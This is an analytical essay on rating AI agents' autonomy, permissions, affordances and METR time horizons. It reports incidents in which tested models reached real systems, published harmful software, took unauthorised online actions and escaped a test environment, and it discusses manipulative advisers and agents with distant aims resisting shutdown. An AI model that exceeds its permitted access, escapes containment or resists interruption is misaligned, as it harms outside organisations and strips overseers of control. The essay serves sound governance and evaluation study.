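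A certificate would lapse when the agent or its surroundings changed, for example if the agent were given a tool that edits a database or moved from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. This deals with the problem of outdated grades, but an agent that gains new tools every week would nearly always be awaiting renewal unless the certifying body treated most changes as minor. The proposal allows for a faster procedure in such cases.

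It is harder to certify that the agent will go "no higher" than its certified level. An L3 certificate is reassuring in a hospital only if the agent will still try to consult someone when it is busy, when nobody answers, or when it could finish faster alone. The certifying body must therefore test whether the agent keeps to its role.

### Assisted evaluation

The test that Feng and colleagues propose is an "assisted evaluation". The agent works on benchmark tasks while a standby user, either a person or another AI, is available to help. The testers first set a threshold T, such as a minimum completion rate. They then proceed as follows:

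1. They run the agent with no help from the user. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is L5.
2. If it falls short, they run it again, and the user now does what an L4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting actions. The user keeps a record of every involvement.
3. If it still falls short, the user adds L3 activities such as giving advice and preferences, and so on down the levels until the agent reaches T.
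4. They use the records from the successful round to assign the level.

An L1 agent would need five rounds of testing, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down from there.

An agent's level depends heavily on T. If testers raise T to demand higher quality, the same agent appears less autonomous. For example, an agent might complete 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. It would be L5 if T were 60%, L4 if T were 80% and L3 if T were 90%.

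A more basic problem is that the procedure can measure what an agent is capable of, while the definition is about how it was designed. The developers of the L3 research agent made it ask the user which literature to explore, but nobody answers in the first round. If the agent waits for a reply, it fails, and a later round will correctly place it at L3. But if it carries on after a while, or if the testers disable its questions so that it can run alone, it may well produce a good report. The procedure then rates it L5, although its developers designed it to consult the user.

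The essay itself shows this confusion. It first says that an evaluation should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", but then describes a procedure for finding the minimum involvement that the agent needs. An agent's requests depend largely on its design, while its needs depend on its ability and the difficulty of the task. A better model could therefore raise the grade without any change in how the agent treats its user.

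The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a company releases a weak agent that gives its users no way to intervene except an off-switch. The agent is L5 by definition. It fails the test when it works alone, so the testers add a way to get help that the real product lacks, and it then passes only when someone works closely with it. The procedure therefore assigns it L2, which suggests that someone closely supervises the agent, though in practice no one does.

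Assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs to do certain tasks reliably, which is a good guide to how much autonomy people should give it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* makes a similar point about design: a task that needs a human approver with a weaker model may be safe to delegate fully to a stronger one. To check an agent's actual level, testers would need different tests, such as leaving its questions unanswered to see whether it waits, or refusing an approval to see whether it goes ahead anyway. These tests would fit the certificate's promise much better than a completion rate does.

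A related measure avoids setting a single threshold for human involvement. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines TCR@k as the proportion of tasks that an agent completes with at most k human interventions per task. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks with no intervention and another 25 with one, then TCR@0 is 0.60 and TCR@1 is 0.85. Plotting TCR@k for every k shows how many more tasks the agent completes as each additional intervention is allowed. However, the only interventions counted are approvals of actions that the system can't show comply with a security policy, and the measure assumes that the human always approves. It can't distinguish a collaborator from a consultant, and like assisted evaluation it gives higher scores to more capable agents.

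### The agent that needs one approval

Feng and colleagues also present a case that poses a problem for their own levels. Some AI companies' safety frameworks use the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning revenue, as a threshold for risk. If an L5 agent earns revenue by itself and an L4 agent fails to, such a framework could rate the L5 agent as less safe. But the authors argue that the two agents are about equally risky if the L4 agent would succeed as soon as its user gave one simple approval.

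They cite Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as an example, but its wording is a little different, since earning revenue is not itself a threshold. The policy sets a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. It treats this as a step towards systems that might earn their own revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in large operations. The concern is mainly that these operations would be hard to shut down.

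Whether the two agents are equally risky depends on what the user wants. A user who wants the revenue will approve, so both agents can do the same harm and give that user the same power. The same is true of a user who approves everything without reading it. But a careful user of the agent that needs approval can refuse to let it open a bank account, while the L5 agent's user can only shut everything down, perhaps after the account exists. The risk also depends on what the approval covers, because a single approval to "start the business" may be the last time the agent has to ask, whereas approving each sale keeps a person involved.

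Approval can also come too late to prevent an action. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent a shop lease in San Francisco, $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. According to Thoughtworks' *Governing the autonomous enterprise*, the agent hired staff, and a human approved them only afterwards. That person was neither an L4 approver nor merely an observer.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on autonomy alone. It has a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Needing one approval rather than none could affect whether an agent meets this threshold, but it wouldn't settle the question.

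### Grading capability and permission separately

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil credit the user-role levels with describing human involvement clearly, but object that they come with no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what its mistakes would cost. The two grades in their own framework have these levels:

| Grade | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what remains for the human |
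|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | "Hands on": call the agent for one bounded task at a time |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | "Instructions on": ask for advice, then make the decisions and carry them out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a human defines | "Eyes on": supervise the agent while it carries out a workflow |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": set the goals and limits, and deal with exceptions |
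| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | "Mind off": set policies in advance |

Reviewers start at the permission level that matches the system's capability grade and move down until the company's existing risk questionnaire gives an acceptable result. The system may operate at that level.

ExxonMobil's data-engineering agent, for example, looks after a platform that holds live sensor data from drilling. When someone asks it to fix gaps in the data, a supervisor agent calls one sub-agent to locate the gaps, another to search the logs for the cause, and a third to start a repair job. Each sub-agent is only C3, but the reviewers rated the whole system C4 because the sub-agents together pursue a goal that none of them could achieve alone. Separate ratings would not have shown this, just as they would not show that nobody is in charge of the ten weekend agents.

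The company runs the system at A3, so a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in. It ruled out A4 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the platform. A3 was acceptable because staff can check the results against reliable records, each sub-agent takes only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. Software controls supplement the A3 permission by passing the user's identity with the request through to the tool, limiting repeated loops and preventing anyone from altering the logs. The reviewers also considered A2 viable, with the agent only recommending repairs. The company could switch between A2 and A3 without reassessing the agent's capability.

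The reasons for A3 are in some tension, however. One danger Zheng and colleagues list is that a bad repair might silently lower data quality. A reversible action is safe only if somebody notices that it needs reversing, and the permission grade doesn't show how likely somebody is to notice.

Separate grades solve the problem with assisted evaluation. An agent that could work alone but has to consult its user can be graded C4 and A3, so nobody has to choose between calling it highly autonomous and closely supervised. The two revenue-earning agents are also easier to describe, since they may share a capability grade and differ only in permission. A reviewer can then see that changing one setting would turn the L4 agent into the other, though the grades don't show how much protection that setting provides.

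The split also makes clear that permission depends on the place. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots that is separate from TrustX's framework, gives the example of a robot that may work autonomously in a warehouse but not in a care home, even though its abilities are the same in both. The scheme requires a robot to earn more autonomy through supervised hours, a low rate of human intervention and reliable fallback behaviour. ExxonMobil's procedure leaves more to the reviewers, since the outcome depends entirely on whether they judge the risk acceptable.

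This limits what an outsider can learn from a permission grade. ExxonMobil also has an assistant for oil-field engineers. Its capability grade is C3, but the company keeps its permission grade at A2 because nobody can correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. A simple forecasting assistant might also be at A2, because it can only give advice. So a low permission grade can mean that a system is weak or that its work is dangerous. The capability grade helps a reader tell which is true, but the reader still needs to know why the company chose the permission grade.

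The permission levels also treat different safeguards as equivalent. An agent can qualify for A3 either because a human approves its actions or because someone can reverse the actions it takes without approval. Approval lets a person prevent harm, while reversal only lets them repair it. The lowest two levels are also oddly ordered, because an A1 agent may carry out a bounded task when called, but an A2 agent may only advise. A program that makes a bank transfer on command would fit A1, even though a mistaken transfer may be much harder to put right than bad advice.

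The evidence for the framework so far comes from deployments at the company that designed it. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but they report no test of this and leave studying how judgements vary to future work.

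## What a system can act on

ExxonMobil limited its oil-field assistant to giving advice because of the damage a mistake could do in a well, not because of the assistant's ability or how closely people supervise it. Several schemes grade a system's potential effects directly, by what it can act on and how much it can change there.

A system's environment is whatever it can observe or change, such as a folder of files, a payment service or a warehouse. Its action space is the set of actions it can take in a given deployment. The term "affordance", which Gibson introduced in psychology, connects the two. In an example from *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a chair affords sitting to a human but climbing to a toddler, so an affordance depends on who is acting. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) therefore writes it as a relation φ ⊆ A × O × E between actors, objects and environments. If φ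 stands for deleting a file, (a, o, e) belongs to φ when object o lets actor a delete a file in environment e. A command line might let a coding agent do this on a developer's laptop but not on a read-only server.

The usual definition of affordances in AI safety leaves out the actor's ability. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to a system, and says they determine which of its capabilities it can currently exercise. Internet access counts as an affordance whether or not the model can do anything useful with it. This makes affordances easier to list, but the list will omit a locked server even if the next model could get into it.

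Permission is separate from access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that can open a social media site and read the posts but has no permission to publish any. Another system might have permission to publish but be unable to reach the site.

### The calculator agent and the agent that keeps asking

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and distinguishes it from autonomy with two example agents. The first can call a calculator but can't browse the web. It runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large volumes of calculations unsupervised, so it has high autonomy and low agency. The second has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy. The first agent gives its user fewer chances to step in, but the second could do far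 more damage if its user gave a careless answer.

The definition includes intention, but the example distinguishes the agents by their tools and by how often they consult someone. A rater can therefore grade agency by the range of actions available to an agent, without deciding whether a calculator agent intends anything.

Even the calculator is harmless only because of where its results go. If the application displays them in a spreadsheet that an accountant checks, a mistake does little harm. If a hospital's pumps take their doses from the application, the same agent with the same tool could kill a patient. Raters therefore have to follow an action's effects past the tool to whatever uses its output. *The Loss of Control Playbook* makes a similar point with two military systems, one that only transcribes archive documents and one that helps select targets.

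### The efficacy matrix

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* calls an agent's reach "efficacy" and grades it by combining the agent's causal impact with the kind of environment it works in. Causal impact has four levels. An agent limited to observation can't change anything. Constrained impact is local, temporary and narrow. Intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment.

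A system can act in three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output, base decisions on it or carry it out, as when an AI financial adviser recommends trades. In a physical environment, the agent acts directly on tangible objects, and the results may be impossible to undo.

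The grades below and the examples of AlphaGo, ChatGPT 3.5, Waymo and the infrastructure controller come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The other examples were added for illustration.

| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained | E.1: AlphaGo, which can only play moves in a game of Go | E.2: ChatGPT 3.5, whose replies may influence a reader | E.3: a robot arm that moves parcels between two belts |
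| Intermediate | E.2: an agent that builds lasting towns in a game world | E.3: a planning assistant whose proposals reshape a company | E.4: a Waymo robotaxi |
| Comprehensive | E.3: an agent that can rewrite its whole simulation | E.4: an adviser whom a government always obeys | E.5: an autonomous controller of critical infrastructure |

Below the top row, the grade is E = i + j, where i is the degree of impact (1, 2 or 3) and j is the environment (0, 1 or 2). One more step of impact raises the grade as much as one step towards the physical world, so an agent with total control of a resettable simulation gets the same E.3 as the parcel arm. This assumes that all the steps are the same size, which nobody has shown. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades heuristics and expect that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

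The top row is an exception to the rule, since observation gets E.0 in every column. If a system that only watches a factory gains the ability to move one lever, it goes from E.0 to E.3, while the same change inside a simulation takes it only to E.1. That seems right, because the first lever makes an accident possible. But almost no useful system is E.0. A program that watches security cameras can't change anything itself, but if a guard responds to its alerts, it has an effect through the guard and belongs in the mediated column.

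The paper also suggests measuring impact by empowerment, an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, constrained impact would lie below 0.33, intermediate impact between 0.33 and 0.67, and comprehensive impact above 0.67. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has but not how much the results matter. A program that can draw any picture on its own screen has more empowerment than one that can only choose whether to open a dam's floodgates, because it has more influence over what it will observe next, even though opening the floodgates would flood a valley.

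The matrix also has no column for live digital services. When an agent makes a bank transfer, real money moves, but no person interprets the output and no tangible object moves. Claude Sonnet 3.5 with tools was rated E.3 because it works mainly in a mediated environment but can affect the world more directly through software, and that rating doesn't settle where live digital services belong. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, handle the transfer better with a scale that runs from resettable environments, through bounded live services, to shared social and physical environments where effects are hard to reverse. They also warn against judging an environment by its appearance, since a generated landscape can look endless while running in a resettable simulator, and one short software request can affect a real hospital.

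### Conversation, preset tools and arbitrary code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, grade agents by reading their code instead of running them. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents out of language models. Their scheme has two columns for impact and three for oversight. These are the impact columns:

| Grade | Actions | Environment |
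|---|---|---|
| Lower | None, conversation only | Constrained: limits on internet access, memory and computing power |
| Middle | Preset tools for specific actions | Protected: a container stops the agent from directly changing the machine it runs on |
| Higher | Any action that code can perform | Unconstrained: access to both the internet and the local machine |

The raters looked mainly for particular settings in the code. To grade actions, they checked whether the developer had turned off code execution. If the setting was missing from the code, the application got the highest grade, which is sensible because code execution stays on until the developer turns it off. Eight of the ten applications got the highest action grade and two got the middle one, although the raters agreed less on actions than on anything else. Seven of the ten ran in an unconstrained environment.

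Impact depends on both columns together. An agent that only talks and runs in a container has little impact, while one that can run any code directly on its developer's machine has a great deal. The middle environment grade, "protected", can mislead because the container protects only the developer's machine. For everyone except the developer, that grade can be much the same as "unconstrained". AutoGen's containers, for example, can reach the internet by default, so an agent inside one can't wipe the developer's disk but may still be able to send messages to strangers or place orders.

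"Preset tools" is a broad grade too, since it covers both a search engine and a function that administers a company's servers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, separates these by listing internet search under interaction capabilities, and changing system settings and handling login details under operational ones. It also has a category of cognitive capabilities, such as choosing the right tool for a task. A rater should leave these out when grading the action space because they describe the model.

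### The adviser everyone obeys

Suppose a government always follows the advice of a system that only answers questions but is far better than any human expert. This oracle gets the lowest action grade on Cihon and colleagues' scale. A purely advisory conversation likewise gets 1 out of 10 under the scoring instructions in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which rate how much a test scenario lets a model do. But the oracle is E.4 on the efficacy matrix, because it has comprehensive impact in a mediated environment. A robotaxi, which has intermediate impact in the physical world, is also E.4.

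The grades differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether people would carry out the system's answers. The expected harm from a bad answer is p × H, where p is the probability that people would carry it out and H is the harm it would do if they did. The lowest grade is reasonable if H is small, or if p is close to zero because people examine each answer and discard the dangerous ones. Neither condition holds for the adviser, since p is 1 and H could be the harm from a war.

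The matrix accounts for the people a system acts through by placing mediated environments one grade below physical ones. For the adviser, though, this counts them twice. A system can have comprehensive impact through people only if they already do what it recommends, so its row already depends on their obedience, and its column then lowers the grade because they are involved. If they never refuse, they constrain the system only through delay and the limits of what people can physically do. One could reasonably argue for E.5.

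Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. That is some evidence that people filter advice by the quality of its justification, but a superhuman adviser could presumably supply an excellent justification for terrible advice.

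Stuart Armstrong takes this worry further in *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for an AI that works out the best plan and summarises it for people instead of carrying it out. According to Armstrong, a superintelligent system's plans wouldn't have obvious labels such as "kill all humans". They would list steps like running an algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, so readers would depend on the system's own summary to know where the steps led. If a plan began with murdering particular people, somebody would stop it after one or two murders. But a plan that people abandon halfway doesn't achieve its goal, so a system that ranks plans by their results will favour ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

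One commenter replied that Armstrong had assumed an opaque system, and that people who could inspect its reasoning wouldn't have to trust the summary. This answer works well for a route planner, but less well for a system whose reasoning is too long or difficult for its readers to follow. Commenters also discussed whether the system's score for a plan accounts for how people will react to reading it. If it doesn't, the scoring does less to favor seductive plans.

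E.4 is the better description of the adviser for judging how much harm is possible, because the lowest action grade would put it level with a chatbot that helps with crosswords. The action grade is more useful for judging whether a person can stop the system, since nothing happens until somebody acts on an answer, and they could always refuse. Neither grade shows who gains power, because the adviser is E.4 whether it serves a parliament or one general.

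In defence of Cihon and colleagues, a rater can't learn from source code how readily users do what a system tells them, and the researchers acknowledge that using an agent for something critical also affects its impact. A rater could keep the code-based grade for the software and add an estimate of how often people act on its answers without checking them elsewhere.

### The documented action space and the real one

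All of these grades rely on the rater knowing what the system can reach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends restricting affordances partly because they can be "easily assessed", but in 2026 two organisations failed to correctly assess one of the simplest affordances, an internet connection.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In the tests, a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target's machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access and that the exercise was a simulation. But a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew.

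These models acted on strangers' computers, although the documents described a simulated environment, where the matrix allows no grade above E.3 and nobody outside could be harmed. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, a model published harmful software that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A rater who relied on the documents could have graded the models' abilities correctly and still badly misjudged the risk.

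A model's beliefs about its surroundings can affect what it chooses to do, but they don't change what it can do. Telling a model in its prompt that it has no internet access, for example, doesn't remove any access it has. In July, Anthropic thought that the models had taken the real internet for part of the exercise, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the models had been reckless. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points in the record.

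A separate incident shows the difference between affordance and permission. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took actions online that nobody had authorised. The institute's record of what the model could reach was correct, whereas the record in the misconfigured tests was false. The prompts in those tests also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, so even a careful reader could not have worked out what the models were permitted to do.

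The kind of code inspection that Cihon and colleagues propose might well have missed the problem, because a setting that puts an agent in a container doesn't show whether the container can reach the internet. Apollo Research recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, but nobody had proposed this connection. Anthropic lists measures that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. The general lesson for a rater is to test from inside the environment whether actions the documents rule out actually fail.

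Such a test is valid only for systems no more capable than the one the rater used. Shortly before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The environment would have contained any system unable to find the flaw. The psychologists' sense of "affordance" works better here, because a more capable actor can do more in the same surroundings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* adds that an advanced system might persuade poorly informed users to give it more access. A grade for an action space should therefore be tied to a named model and checked again when a stronger model replaces it.

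### Reversibility, speed and scale of use

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention reversibility, speed and scale as dimensions that could improve their matrix. The type of environment is now a partial proxy for reversibility, since operators can reset a simulation but often can't reset the physical world. But some physical actions, such as moving a chair, are easy to undo, while a digital action such as publishing medical records is permanent.

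*The Loss of Control Playbook* grades harms by severity and persistence. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing further harm and to interrupt the damage already under way. It doesn't include how hard the damage is to undo, so a system that deletes the only copy of an archive and then stops has caused an irreversible harm with almost no persistence. The *Playbook* plots its scenarios on both dimensions but uses the same economic estimate for both, so its graph can't show a case in which severity and persistence differ.

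Speed matters because people need time to notice a mistake. If a system takes r harmful actions an hour, each doing h worth of harm, and t hours pass before someone stops it, the total harm is r × h × t. If a support chatbot starts giving wrong refunds of £20 on a Friday evening, at 60 an hour, and nobody looks for 48 hours, the company loses £57,600. A clerk with the same tools and permission who gave five wrong refunds an hour for just as long would cost it £4,800. The formula understates harms that spread by themselves, such as those from malicious software, because the damage continues after the system has stopped.

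The delay t can be long. Some of the incidents Anthropic reported in July dated back to April, and the two affected organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

The matrix leaves out scale of use because it grades one agent at a time. ChatGPT 3.5 is E.2 whether it has one user or a hundred million. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contains dangerous medical advice and that one recipient in ten acts on it. Someone would then act on dangerous advice about once every three years if the system had 1,000 conversations a day, and about 100 times a day if it had 100 million.

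A chatbot's mistakes are also likely to be similar across users. Different doctors make different errors, so a patient can protect herself by getting a second opinion, but asking the same model again may only repeat the mistake. The model's operator can shift the advice all its users receive with a single change. A widely used chatbot could therefore have a very large impact through its users even if none of them was especially obedient.

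## How long a system works and how far ahead it plans

The damage an agent does before anyone notices depends partly on its running time, which is how long it works before it stops. People sometimes call this its "time horizon", but they also use that term for two other quantities. One is task difficulty, measured as the time a skilled person would need for the task. The other is the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the system considers results when it makes choices.

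Suppose that a company asks a coding agent to find out why its payroll program underpays part-time staff. A skilled programmer would need five hours. The agent finishes in ten minutes and aims at nothing beyond a repaired program that passes its tests. Other systems combine the three quantities differently, as in these invented cases:

| System | Task difficulty | Running time | Planning horizon |
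|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that repairs the payroll program | 5 hours | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Program that restarts a website whenever it crashes | 1 minute per restart | Years | The next few minutes |
| Chatbot that recommends a pension plan | 2 hours | 30 seconds | 40 years, if it chooses by the user's income in retirement |

The best-known time horizons, from the evaluation group METR, measure task difficulty. Running time is easy to record, and Anthropic has measured it in Claude Code. The planning horizon is much harder to observe, since a log records what a system did but not which results it was trying to achieve.

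### METR's tasks and human baselines

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

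To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. The paper draws on more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. According to *Think Fast* (2026), METR timed 563 attempts by 140 people at HCAST, the largest of its three sets of tasks, in an environment matched to the agents'. Without that match, a difference in affordances could have been mistaken for a difference in ability. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours, whereas the arithmetic mean would be five. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

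Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, whatever β is.

Suppose an invented model has h = 5 hours and β = 0.6 per doubling, with logarithms taken to base 2. A 40-hour task is three doublings longer than a 5-hour one, so x = 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8, and the model succeeds about 14% of the time. At its 80% horizon, σ(x) = 0.8, so x is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than 5 hours, or about one hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

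The same curve puts the invented model's 99% horizon at about 90 seconds, but the curve is not reliable that far out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% horizons would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The lack of reliable 99% estimates is a problem for anyone deciding what to let an agent do unsupervised, because 50% reliability is far too low for most important work.

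A horizon also averages over very different tasks. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The estimates in 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, and the new estimates imply a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The figures below come from that release, except the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which appears in Cotra's post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

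| Model | 50% horizon (task difficulty) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can't do in order to locate its horizon, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

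*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, finds that capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

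The human times are a weak point too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. METR suspects that its human times are instead too long, because its contractors lack the background of someone who does the job every day.

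Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Hours measure human effort rather than how much better one model is than another, even though they look more like a proper unit of measurement than the numbers of autonomy levels do.

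Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

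Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment in the agents' favour. Extrapolations of METR's trend give figures 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from comparing different people's working times. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of METR's own programming work as the staff who maintained the code. A 16-minute job for an OpenAI researcher might therefore take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours. This explains much of the 33-fold gap but not all of it, and the rest probably comes from real work being messier than METR's tasks.

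### From a long horizon to a dangerous system

A long horizon might make a system more dangerous for any of these reasons:

1. The longer a system works between checks, the more it can do before a person notices a mistake.
2. Errors compound, because later work builds on earlier mistakes.
3. A system with distant aims has more reason to acquire resources and resist interruption, since resources and continued operation help with almost any distant aim.

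METR's time horizon measures only task difficulty. In arguments that systems with longer horizons are more dangerous, "horizon" refers to a different quantity, so those arguments don't show that a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's scale is more dangerous than one with a 1-hour horizon.

**More work between checks.** Testing this premise requires knowing how long the system runs and when people check it, and METR's number measures neither. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the provider and the set-up. The website program in the first table can run for years unchecked, although each of its tasks is trivial. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but an agent that settles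 a thousand one-hour insurance claims in a row has as many opportunities to go wrong unnoticed as one working on a single enormous project.

Task difficulty helps predict how much there will be to check. The payroll agent works 30 times as fast as a programmer, so a manager who checks every ten minutes finds five hours of human work each time. If reviewing it properly takes an hour, the manager will soon fall behind or start skimming. Frequent checks can therefore give less protection than their timing suggests, and the problem gets worse as agents become able to do harder work in the same ten minutes.

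Errors compound as jobs get longer. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and no mistake is ever corrected, a 100-step job has a 37% chance of finishing without an error, while a 500-step job has less than a 1% chance. The premise should therefore include both the number of steps and the rate of uncorrected errors.

METR's number is evidence about that rate, but it counts against the argument. A model with a longer horizon generally fails less often at tasks of any given length. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons partly to models adapting better to their mistakes. In 12 of the 31 failed GPT-4 attempts they sampled, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in 2 of 32.

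Failures also don't seem to build up steadily with task length. If a model had the same chance of a fatal error in every hour of human-equivalent work, its 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. The measured gap is four to six times, so success falls off more gradually than it would with a constant chance of error. GPT-5's results suggest that this is because a model may consistently fail one two-hour task but reliably complete another.

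The risk returns if people respond to better models by giving them longer tasks. If the owner of the hypothetical model moves it from one-hour to five-hour tasks, its failure rate rises from 20% to 50%. The harm depends on the kind of failure. A payroll repair that fails its tests wastes a little time, but one that passes them and underpays people for a year does much more harm. METR's tasks provide little evidence about how harmful mistakes would be. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that very few of them are "punishing".

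Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous. An agent that can do a 12-hour hacking task is plainly more of a threat in the wrong hands than one that can't do a 10-minute task. Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones.

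Only the planning horizon shows how distant a system's aims are. Suppose an agent could spend two hours obtaining an administrator's password that would then save it ten minutes a day. If the agent is planning only for today's report, getting the password is a waste of time. If it is planning for its output over the next year, the password saves about 59 hours overall. Being switched off tonight would also prevent nearly everything the agent with the one-year horizon is working towards, while the agent with the one-day horizon would lose nothing.

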